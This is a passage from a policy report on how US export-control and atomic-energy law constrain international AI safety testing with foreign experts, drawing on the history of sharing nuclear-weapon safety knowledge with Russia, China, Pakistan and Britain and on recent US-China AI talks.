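The EAR problem is therefore smaller than it first appears. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the deemed-export rule with a Canadian in Manhattan and a British citizen in Palo Alto, but both countries belong to the Australia Group, and the lawyers acknowledge that this may be enough for many companies. The harder cases involve experts from other countries and answers that include military data. The company can't rule out such answers in advance, because it is running the test to find out what the model will produce.

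American testers also worry that coaxing a model into describing a weapon might count as support under the rule that bars US persons from supporting weapons programs. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, since a good-faith test is meant to prevent such weapons, but they want BIS to confirm this in writing.

### Applying for a license

Whoever controls the transfer applies for the license. Here that is the company, but an outside testing firm that shows the material to its own foreign staff would have to apply for itself. The applicant files electronically and describes the technology, its classification, the recipient and the intended use. For a foreign employee, the applicant normally also describes the person's background and how it will limit what that person sees. If the company first asks BIS to classify the technology, BIS should answer within 14 days.

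The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets the timetable for license applications. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must ask for any missing information, return the application if no license is necessary, make a decision, or refer the case to other departments. The Defense, Energy and State departments may review any application. They have 30 days to make a recommendation, and if they don't respond, BIS assumes they have no objection. They can discuss chemical and biological cases in a group called the Shield, which the State Department chairs.

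If the departments disagree, the case can go up through three committees and then to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting the time when the applicant is answering questions, officials are checking the recipient, or they are waiting for assurances from a foreign government.

For the Brazilian biologist, reviewers would ask whether the release would make a "material contribution" to biological weapons. They would consider the purpose of the test, his reliability, the security of his workplace and Brazil's record on non-proliferation. A defensive purpose would help the company, but reviewers would also want to know where his notes will end up.

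If BIS intends to refuse, it must give its reasons, as far as national security allows, and state what changes would make it reconsider. The company then has 20 days to respond, and it can appeal a final refusal.

A license covers only the technology, uses and parties that the company described in its application. BIS can attach conditions, such as a ban on release to nationals of particular countries, and the company must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them. A license to send technology to a laboratory also covers the laboratory's permanent employees unless a condition excludes them, so the company need not apply for each one. BIS can revoke a license without notice. If the company made a false or misleading statement to get the license, it is void from the day of issue.

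### Sixty-two days for a six-week test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 in 2023. If the company applies on the first day of its six-week test and waits the average time, the license arrives 20 days after the test ends.

Some exporters report much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes an early 2026 survey of 31 technology firms, in which 56 percent put their average wait at more than 180 days. Some complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports. Most of the firms were large chip companies with business in China, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how long a Brazilian biologist would wait. A July letter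 published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) links the delays to the loss of roughly 20 percent of the Commerce Department's staff.

Applications under the ITAR go to the State Department, and the Defense Department's export control office leads the technical review of those State refers to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*. A State Department official said processing took an average of 43 days over the previous three years, Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Denied Just 3 Korea Export Applications Over Last 3 Years* (2025) reports. That is faster than BIS but still a day longer than the test. A company whose material falls under both sets of rules has to apply to both State and BIS.

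The best way to deal with the delay is to apply before there is a model to test. Both departments can approve repeated transfers to named foreigners over several years, so a company that tests every new model could get one authorization for its regular experts. But the application is hard to draft because the company has to describe knowledge that no model has produced yet. A description that is too narrow may not cover a surprising answer, while reviewers may refuse one that is too broad. The authorization also won't name a specialist whom the company finds halfway through the test.

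### Exceptions for government and cybersecurity work

License Exception GOV covers several kinds of government work, and its text in eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* includes two provisions that might help the Brazilian biologist. The Defense or Energy Department can authorize an export by official written request or directive. A company can also transfer technology under a contract with a US agency, if the contract provides for it. An agency that wanted the test could therefore commission it and write the biologist's access into the contract.

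Other parts of the exception are less useful than they sound. One covers joint programs between the United States and foreign governments, but excludes anything controlled to prevent the spread of chemical or biological weapons. Another lets companies send many listed items to the agencies of allied governments for official use within their own countries. This could help the British institute with other kinds of tests, but it excludes the listed hacking tools and items controlled for nuclear reasons.

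Those tools have their own exception in section 740.22 of the EAR, which lets companies share listed cybersecurity items with most foreign recipients. It doesn't apply if the company knows or has reason to know that someone will use the items to break into a system without its owner's permission. A company that tests whether its model can hack may therefore be able to work with foreign specialists without first getting a license. No comparable exception exists for work with specialists who test a model's knowledge of pathogens.

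For military items, the ITAR now have an exemption for Britain and Australia. Under eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, transfers within and between the three countries need no license if both sides qualify. An American company qualifies by registering with the State Department, and a British or Australian company by becoming an "Authorized User". More than 700 organizations had done so when the final rule appeared in the Federal Register (2025). The same rule added British and Australian national government agencies, which should include the institute.

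The exemption might let the institute help evaluate a model built for military drones. It does not cover the pathogen test because, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, the State Department's list of excluded technologies includes controlled information about biological agents. The institute's biologist can therefore see most civilian pathogen technology without a license but would need one to see military pathogen technology.

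### Four ways to run the test

The company could apply for licenses and wait, which is the safest course legally. This takes little time if the company already has a multi-year authorization. Otherwise, it has to delay the release or release the model before the experts have finished.

The company could instead use only Americans. A citizens-only rule is stricter than export law requires, because it excludes the Chinese biologist with a green card, and excluding her could break the US law against discrimination by citizenship status. Limiting the team to US persons is lawful if the controls require it, but the company loses the Brazilian and, for military data, the British expert. In a small field, that may mean losing the person who would have noticed the dangerous answer. Bloomfield and colleagues point to a recent paper in *Science*, by researchers at American, British and Swiss institutions,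 that exposed weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped to repair them.

A third option is to give the foreign experts less detail. The Brazilian could write questions from published papers and advise on how to score the answers, while US persons read what the model produces. He could also work on a harmless organism that poses similar technical problems. Both methods are useful for routine testing, but he can't catch a mistake in an answer he hasn't seen, and a model may handle the harmless organism differently from a dangerous one.

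Companies maintain such a division of work with a *technology control plan*, a written set of rules about who may see what. Universities and defense contractors have used these plans for years. For this test, the company would give each expert access only to permitted material, keep the restricted answers on separate accounts, log every session with the model, train the staff and check the logs regularly. Just Security recommends such plans for AI companies' internal models generally, because a foreign employee could accidentally elicit controlled information from an unreleased model. A plan can keep the company from needing a license, and it can support an application for one, but it does not replace a license.

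The fourth option is to test under government authority, using the contract route in License Exception GOV. The company could then include the Brazilian without a separate license, and officials may know about threats that the company does not. But an agency would have to want the test, negotiate a contract and keep to the company's schedule. The exception also doesn't cover ITAR data, which would need a separate approval or exemption.

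Most companies could sensibly combine these options. A core team of US persons would handle the military questions, experts from Australia Group countries would join for most of the rest, and the company would apply early for permission to include the few other experts it expects to need. This works less well for a small testing firm that has no export lawyer and gets its contract a month before the release.

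### Proposals for a faster route

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorizations to test models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licenses. It listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

Bloomfield and colleagues propose two steps. First, BIS and the State Department would publish guidance confirming that good-faith testing does not break the rule on US persons, and promise to answer test-related applications quickly. They would then create an exception for approved organizations, which they could limit to experts from low-risk countries. The organizations would have to screen staff, keep records for the government and accept audits.

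The guidance would cost little and carry little risk. The exception is harder to defend, because a good test deliberately produces the kind of information that the controls exist to contain. A company that collects a model's most dangerous answers, with experts' corrections, has assembled something a weapons program would like to steal. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a good-faith test, since a company could describe ordinary product development that way. Agencies already struggling with their licensing work would have to carry out the audits.

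There is also little evidence that the rules have caused harm. Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a test that the rules stopped or delayed, and their main evidence from industry is OpenAI's complaint. Companies may be reluctant to discuss such cases in public, so some may have gone unreported. But an exception limited to low-risk countries might add little under the EAR, since most listed pathogen technology already goes to Australia Group members without a license. It would help more under the ITAR, which requires authorization even for close allies, but officials also have the most reason to be careful there.

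A narrower reform would be for the government to vet a pool of foreign specialists once, in advance, so that any approved company could call on them at short notice. Companies could then add a specialist halfway through a test, and the government would still have a say over who sees the material.

### Why nuclear testing is stricter

An export license allows a company to share controlled, unclassified knowledge, but it can't authorize anyone to see Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that is classified from the moment it is created. Access to Restricted Data requires both a security clearance and an official need to know.

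A company that tests alone may therefore end up with secret information on an ordinary office computer if its staff get a model to produce an accurate detail of a weapon's design. The staff may not be able to tell, because confirming that the detail is accurate would take someone with a clearance.

Unclassified nuclear knowledge is also harder to share. The Energy Department's Part 810 rules apply, and BIS has a general policy of extended review or denial for Chinese recipients of items that would contribute directly and significantly to nuclear weapons.

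Companies have therefore left the most sensitive part of the work to the government. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, and NNSA specialists tested its models. The NNSA later gave the company a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials had prepared the list at a level of secrecy that let them share it with the company's engineers. Anthropic used the list to build a filter. In August 2025 it reported that, in a trial on invented conversations, the filter flagged about 95 percent of those related to weapons and none of the harmless ones.

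This division of labor lets the engineers build a safeguard without learning the secrets behind it. But they have to trust the officials' judgment, and a foreign institute can't repeat the government's tests without access to secret material.

### Whether the provider exports each answer

Once the company releases the model, anyone abroad can ask it the questions the biologists asked. If an answer contains controlled technology, providing it may count as an export, and lawyers disagree about who the exporter would be.

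Just Security argues that the company is the exporter, at least when it both develops a closed model and offers it to the public. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. The user abroad is the recipient, so the user can't be the exporter. The company decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil liability for an export violation doesn't depend on intent, so the company could still be liable if a user tricked the model. An answer also doesn't count as published just because anyone can use the model, since the model writes each answer for one person.

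The company's best reply comes from BIS's opinions on cloud computing, under which a firm that rents out computing power is generally not the exporter of what its customers produce with it. The company could argue that a user directs the model much as an engineer directs a rented computer. The comparison is weak in the cases that matter most, when a user asks how to make a controlled item, because the model then supplies the know-how that an engineer would bring to a rented computer.

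A more practical objection is that no provider could comply. An export lawyer may need hours to classify one document, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can hide. The provider would have to do the same for every answer within seconds. It could instead block every subject on the control lists, but the model would be useless for much of engineering. Just Security accepts this and asks the government to set strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones for the rest.

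No court has decided the question. Just Security has the stronger argument about closed models based on the text of the regulations, but every large provider probably breaks the rule as Just Security reads it, so officials are likely to enforce it selectively. Companies still have a reason to test, because they may be liable for their models' answers and need biologists to help them find out what those answers contain.

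### Penalties and the conviction of John Roth

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who willfully violates the EAR faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Civil penalties can reach about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 53 civil cases with penalties totaling about $108 million. The chip-design software firm Cadence accounted for $95 million of that, so the other 52 cases averaged around $250,000. BIS also sent 455 warning letters, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions.

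Officials discover some violations by inspection. BIS made 1,840 checks on foreign recipients in 73 countries that year. An inspector can count machines in a warehouse but can't see what someone learned in a meeting, so cases about knowledge depend more on emails, contracts and colleagues' testimony. Companies also report their own mistakes, often hoping for a smaller penalty.

The best-known case against an academic is that of John Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee. In 2004 the US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company that Roth partly owned, to develop devices that use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to control the flight of military drones. Roth worked on the project as a consultant. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), he signed a subcontract acknowledging that the project's second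 phase was subject to export controls, and the contracts barred foreigners from the work.

Roth nevertheless proposed two of his graduate students for the project, an American and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Daniel Sherman, a former student of Roth's who helped run the company, objected. They agreed that the American would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. But Dai eventually got access to the weekly reports.

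When Dai was about to finish his doctorate, Roth wanted to replace him with an Iranian student. Sherman objected again, and Roth turned to the university for support. An administrator sent him to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer. Roth told her that the subject was in the public domain. She looked into it, told him by email and telephone that the data were controlled, and warned him not to take anything from the project's second phase on an upcoming trip to China.

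In May 2006 Roth went to China to lecture, carrying a printed project report, a flash drive with other reports, and a laptop with a proposal for a second military project. Nobody opened the electronic files there. But Roth also had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account.

A jury convicted him in September 2008 on all 17 counts: one of conspiracy, 15 of exporting military items and data without a license, and one of wire fraud. He received a 48-month prison sentence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Export Controls and the "Deemed Export" Issue* (2011). The appeals court upheld the convictions in January 2011.

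Roth argued that the data were not military, because the team planned to test the devices on a commercial aircraft first and he had left the project before the devices went on any aircraft. The Sixth Circuit replied that the controls apply to every stage of a project whose final aim is a military item. The same reasoning could apply to early safety research on a model meant for weapons, though not to research on a general chatbot that a soldier might use.

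Roth also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the US list of military items. The court held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. Burns recounts that Roth took that point to the Supreme Court without success.

This standard still protects people who make honest mistakes. The trial judge had told the jury that it could not convict Roth for negligence, or if he believed in good faith that his conduct was lawful. A tester who misreads a difficult entry on pathogens is therefore unlikely to go to prison, although the company could still have to pay a civil penalty. Roth could not credibly claim a mistake, because he had signed the subcontract and Witherspoon had told him in writing that the data were controlled.

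## How nuclear safety knowledge was shared under non-proliferation rules

An export license permits one exporter to make only the transfers it has described. The US government has also faced the larger problem of how to help another country make its nuclear weapons harder to steal, set off by accident or launch without orders, while not making them better weapons. It gave Russia a lot of this help after the Cold War and gave China a little. Most of the help it gave Pakistan is secret. The law on nuclear knowledge is much stricter than the law on AI, so officials had to find ways to share safety knowledge under rules that forbade nearly all sharing at the outset.

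### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The people who have the weapon cannot set off a nuclear explosion without a code held by a higher authority. The United States developed these locks in the 1960s. *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, a Congressional Research Service report (Squassoni, 2005), cites Congress's worry about loose control of American weapons in Europe as one explanation.

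The argument for sharing lock technology with a rival is that a lock on a nuclear weapon also protects the owner's enemies, because a thief or a rogue officer could start a war that neither government wants. The argument against is that locks make weapons easier to deploy. A government that does not trust its field units may keep its warheads in a vault or in pieces, but once it has locks, it can hand out assembled weapons with less worry. This was a serious objection in South Asia, where the United States was trying to keep India and Pakistan from deploying their weapons at all.

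### What three governments learned

The Soviet Union could learn about the locks on American nuclear weapons from public statements. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke about American safeguards against unauthorized use at an arms control conference in Michigan. Such a speech could reveal that the safeguards existed without revealing how to build them. In a 1971 agreement, each government promised to maintain and improve its own arrangements against accidental or unauthorized use as it saw fit, but neither had to show those arrangements to the other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites Cold War cooperation on the locks as a precedent for keeping a competitor safer. Neither the speech nor the agreement establishes how much American information helped Soviet designers.

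Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalled in an oral history interview that China had asked directly for help with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) retells his account. Agnew's hosts made the request in 1982, when he visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, and he took it to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, he said, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. A 1994 Los Alamos paper speculated that China might by then have had help with locks from Russia.

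The evidence on Pakistan consists mainly of press reports, denials and remarks by politicians. In October 2001 journalists reported that the United States was helping to keep Pakistan's weapons safe, but Squassoni found the reports still unconfirmed in 2005. When The New York Times published a longer account in November 2007, Pakistan's Foreign Office called it distorted and exaggerated, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). The Foreign Office also acknowledged that Pakistan had tried to learn from other countries' best practices, within "red lines" that it said had always been clear. Former president Pervez Musharraf told a journalist in 2009 that Pakistan had given State Department experts insight into its command system and site security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*. None of these statements establishes that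 the United States supplied locks.

### Whether advice on locks counts as assistance

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. It also bars them from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or to acquire control over them.

The argument that advice on locks is forbidden assistance starts from that second promise. According to Squassoni, the negotiators meant "manufacture" to cover the whole process. A country that builds a lock into its warheads is still manufacturing them, and a better lock gives its leaders firmer control. She thinks the treaty's matching ban on receiving help would presumably cover help with locks too.

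The opposing case is that a lock neither creates a weapon nor makes it more powerful, and that a country with a working arsenal has already acquired nuclear weapons. The negotiators' concern about "control" was mostly that allies might gain the power to decide on the use of American weapons in Europe, which has little to do with a country locking its own weapons. US officials also told Congress in 1968 that the treaty specifies what states may not do, not what they may do, so it may allow help that it does not mention.

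The State Department had published no legal view on the question by 2005. In practice, its lawyers looked at how close the help came to the weapons program. Food aid frees money that a government could spend on bombs, but nobody treats it as nuclear assistance. Money that a government could easily redirect is more legally doubtful, and advice on the warhead itself is the most doubtful. This test is easy to apply at the extremes, but it counts against safety measures because the most effective ones are often inside the weapon.

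Whether help is allowed also depends on who receives it. The treaty recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's status, so the ban on assistance did not apply to it. India and Pakistan first tested after that date, so the treaty treats them as non-nuclear-weapon states, and the ban applies to them even though they have nuclear weapons.

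China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, so it met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state even though it did not join the treaty until 1992. The reason Agnew remembered for the refusal therefore fits the treaty badly. He may have misremembered it, or officials may have used the treaty as shorthand for a policy against helping China. Their own atomic energy law gave them a firmer legal ground for refusing.

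### What the Atomic Energy Act allows

The act forbids exchanging Restricted Data with other nations unless one of its exceptions applies, according to the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*. Some information on the safety, security and firing of weapons is Restricted Data or belongs to a related secret category. A government official who wants to explain a lock in detail to another country therefore needs an exception.

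Section 2164, which follows the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, contains four provisions for sharing such data with other countries. All four require a formal agreement for cooperation, except for some arrangements that predate the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

- Civilian nuclear data, including data on health and safety, may go to another nation, but not data on the design or fabrication of weapons.
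- An ally may receive what it needs for defense planning, training, assessing enemies and building compatible delivery systems.
- An ally that has made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" may receive weapons data, if it needs them to improve its own weapons.
- Since October 1994, another nation may receive data needed to control and account for weapons and their materials, to verify a treaty or to set standards for classification.

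The third exception permits the sharing of weapons data only when the data are necessary to improve the recipient's ability to design, develop or make weapons. It therefore does not cover data shared to make a rival's weapons safer without otherwise improving them. The requirement that the recipient contribute to mutual defense is a separate obstacle to sharing with a rival.

The fourth exception is much closer to what such a person needs. The president must determine that sharing will promote both countries' security and will not create an unreasonable risk, but the recipient does not have to be an ally or to have made progress with weapons. "Control" of weapons might include locks, although the text does not mention them. But the exception was not available when Agnew brought back China's request, and it does not override Article I, so it would not settle the question for Pakistan.

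### Russia and the Nunn-Lugar program

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left thousands of nuclear weapons in the care of unpaid guards and failing institutions. That year Congress passed a statute, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Defense Department pay to secure and destroy former Soviet weapons. A US-Russian agreement of June 1992 covered matters such as liability, taxes and US checks on how Russia used the equipment it received. The program spread to other departments and other former Soviet states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, considers the removal of nuclear weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the program's most important task.

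Much of the help was physical. The United States supplied storage containers, bullet-proof blankets and secure rail cars, and helped to build a plutonium store at Mayak. At sites with nuclear material, teams first installed bars on windows, blast-proof doors and fences, and later added sensors and cameras. Energy Department officials found that guards at one site were leaving their posts to collect firewood, so the officials gave the guards blankets.

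Little of this taught Russia anything about making a warhead. The programs for guarding weapons in transit and storage covered only weapons and material that Russia had taken out of service. Squassoni explains that this let American officials avoid the question of whether they were improving Russia's active arsenal.

Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together until 2005 under a December 1994 agreement on warhead safety and security. They studied how to store and monitor nuclear material and how to verify disarmament, and they shared procedures and general techniques but not designs. The new exception in the Atomic Energy Act might have let them share more, but it requires an agreement for cooperation. The two governments never concluded one, and the work stayed unclassified.

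By early 2005, according to Lugar, the program had separated 6,564 Russian warheads from their missiles, more than 30,000 tactical weapons had been placed in storage, and thousands of weapons scientists had been given civilian work. These figures come from a sponsor of the program, and separating a warhead from its missile does not destroy it. Russia had also agreed to many of the cuts in the START I treaty, so the American money probably sped up the cuts more than it enlarged them. Access was a persistent problem. One assessment cited in Squassoni's Congressional Research Service report found that most of Russia's nuclear material remained outside the protection program because Americans could not enter the sensitive sites.

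Even so, the program reached far more weapons than any other effort of its kind. Russia's legal status helped, but so did the two governments' shared fear of theft. Neither thought that better physical security would help the other win a war.

### The narrower program with China

Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and led much of its contact with Chinese weapons scientists. His history combines his memories with letters, trip reports and laboratory papers, and he clearly believes in the cooperation he describes.

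In May 1994 Hecker and his colleagues sent the Energy Department a paper proposing work with China. They had concluded from conversations that China kept its weapons safe through careful handling rather than safe design. Its warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if a weapon's conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. In late July Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, sent a letter authorizing exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories. An article by a Sandia laboratory engineer dates the program from that letter. Hecker accepts that the letter gave formal permission but credits the program to more than a decade of earlier contact between scientists.

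After a visit to China that October, Hecker recommended starting with basic research, the conversion of defense work to civilian uses, non-proliferation and weapons safety. The State Department approved only non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, oversaw the contacts. The laboratories could discuss guarding and counting nuclear material, verifying agreements and controlling exports, but not preventing the accidents that had worried them most.

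The officials' caution had some basis. Hecker's hosts told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. That same week, on October 7, 1994, China conducted a test he did not know about. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang has since concluded that it was meant to demonstrate principles for a more advanced warhead, which later allowed China to put several warheads on one missile. Zhang also describes a test in July 1996 that China said had demonstrated a less sensitive explosive, which is a gain in safety. China was using the same series of tests to make its weapons both safer and more advanced, so an American adviser could not easily have helped with one without helping with the other.

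The approved work produced results. By July 1994, before the program formally began, five Chinese scientists had completed long visits to American laboratories to study safeguards. Hecker credits their group with founding China's nuclear material accounting system, which the group first applied at two power plants. The program held five major workshops in its first two years. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

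A congressional inquiry then ended the cooperation. The committee, led by Representative Christopher Cox, had begun by examining Loral and Hughes, two American satellite companies that launched on Chinese rockets. The complaint was that these dealings had made China's rockets, and by extension its missiles, more reliable. Satellite companies want their launches to succeed, but help with making a rocket reliable can also improve a missile. Loral later paid $14 million and Hughes $32 million over ITAR charges.

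The committee's 1999 report concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs, and suspicion fell on Los Alamos. Prosecutors charged one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, with mishandling restricted information but not with espionage. The scandal ended the approved exchanges, even though they did not cover warhead design.

Later work relied more on civilian institutions. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how a Stanford University center worked with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020 on subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism. According to NTI (2026), strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. NTI helped hold an unofficial dialogue near Beijing in July 2026.

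### The exception for Britain

On July 2, 1958, Congress added an exception to the Atomic Energy Act for allies that had made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. It let them receive information that officials withheld from everyone else. At the time, only Britain qualified. On July 3, the United States and Britain signed their Mutual Defence Agreement, which allows them to exchange classified information on the design, development and fabrication of nuclear weapons.

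Article I still bars the United States from giving a finished warhead to any recipient, including Britain. But the ban on assistance covers only non-nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty counts Britain as a nuclear-weapon state. The United States may therefore help Britain build a more powerful weapon, while its lawyers hesitate over helping Pakistan put locks on an existing one. Under both the treaty and the statute, who receives the knowledge matters more than whether it makes anyone safer.

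Even when the law allowed American officials to share knowledge with another country, that country was not always interested. Squassoni cites an account by Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, two historians of the locks, in which American officials tried to describe the technology to the British and found them not very curious.

### Five legal devices

Officials used five main devices to share safety knowledge without sharing weapons. Most programs combined several.

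1. **A statute for the purpose.** The Nunn-Lugar law gave the Defense Department money and authority for work that no ordinary program covered. Congress could set conditions, and officials did not have to stretch an older power.
2. **A government agreement.** The 1992 agreement with Russia settled who bore the risks and who could inspect what. China's program rested on a State Department letter, which was quicker to produce but gave the work less political protection.
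3. **General principles without designs.** A speech or briefing can explain why a safeguard is worth having and leave the recipient's engineers to build it.
4. **Unclassified parallel work.** Specialists can practice on a civilian problem that resembles the secret one, as they did in Beijing in 1998. For Pakistan, the Congressional Research Service report suggested briefings on security at sensitive American sites that need not be nuclear.
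5. **Equipment without its inner workings.** A guard can use a sensor or a secure rail car without learning how to make it. The recipient must trust the supplier, though, and few governments would put a foreign device that they could not inspect inside a warhead.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

These methods apply unevenly to AI, because knowing a principle in software brings someone closer to having the product. A physicist who hears that a weapon can have a coded lock still needs engineers, parts and access to the warhead, while an AI researcher who hears the central idea of a new training method may be able to try it that afternoon. A description without the code can therefore still reveal most of the invention. RAND warns that help with the safety of Chinese AI could also advance its capabilities, and suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting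 instead of technical matters. This would avoid most legal problems, but it would also exclude most of what a safety researcher wants to know, much as the China program excluded the topic of accidental explosions.

Some AI work is easier to share without revealing the sensitive knowledge behind it. A company can let a foreign laboratory submit a model's answers to a deception monitor on the company's own servers and return only scores. This resembles supplying equipment without revealing how it works, and it raises the same question of trust. The laboratory would be sending its model's answers to a competitor and could not check whether the monitor worked as described.

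Ownership is a larger difference. The American weapons laboratories worked for the Energy Department, so once the State Department had approved an exchange, the government could tell its own scientists to take part. Most advanced AI models and the methods behind them belong to private companies. If the US government promised to share a company's training method with China, it would still need the company's consent or some legal power to take it. The company might refuse because the method is worth money, and unlike Los Alamos, it would have shareholders and competitors to consider.

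Private ownership can also make sharing easier. The arrangements for sharing nuclear safety knowledge were needed because of a general ban on sharing Restricted Data. Most unpublished AI safety methods are EAR99 and face no such ban, so the harder task is usually persuading the owner to share them.

AI law also has no counterpart to the nuclear-weapon states, because no treaty names the countries or companies that may hold an advanced model. Nobody therefore breaks an equivalent of Article I by making a foreign model safer. When Congress encouraged talks with India and Pakistan on nuclear security in 2002, its negotiators had to add that the talks would not amount to recognition as nuclear-weapon states. An American company that helps a Chinese developer repair a safeguard needs no such disclaimer, because its help does not confer a legal status.

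But because the treaty fixed the class of permitted holders and Russia was in it, officials could also help Russia without arguing over Article I. An official who wants to approve help for a Chinese AI developer has no similar rule to cite. The decision depends on control lists, the recipient and current policy toward China, and a later official can reverse it even if the technology and the developer haven't changed.

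## Writing an AI safety agreement that the law permits

Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI safety, test models together and warn each other of accidents. These promises are not export licenses, so an engineer who relies on one still has to work through the six steps. Anyone drafting an agreement should therefore know which of its terms people could lawfully carry out.

### What allies already do

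Britain and the United States each set up a government institute for testing advanced models in late 2023, and in April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding on joint testing. The institutes are now called the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites two results of such cooperation. In December 2024 the two institutes reported on a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, and a wider network of institutes ran a pilot exercise with test software from Britain and Singapore.

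This work needed little help from export lawyers, because most of what the institutes exchange is EAR99 and US rules place few restrictions on exports to Britain. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that the arrangement was weak because the memorandum gave the British institute no right to an exemption.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds no substantive agreement or concrete project in what the two governments published afterwards. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risks then lapsed until 2026.

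President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but not AI. The American account came instead from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who called the planned talks one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

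Officials discussed AI in September during trade consultations, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Xi then made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, and each government published its own list of results. The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has the same two items but uses "AI" throughout and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

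Neither government has published a signed text on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, and the two lists published shortly afterwards do not change that. The Chinese list records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication, but it mentions no such document for AI.

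The lists also leave out how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

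The November talks may not have happened. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but gives no result from an AI dialogue. Five days later, a caption in a column in the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as due in November. By early December neither government appeared to have confirmed a session or published an outcome.

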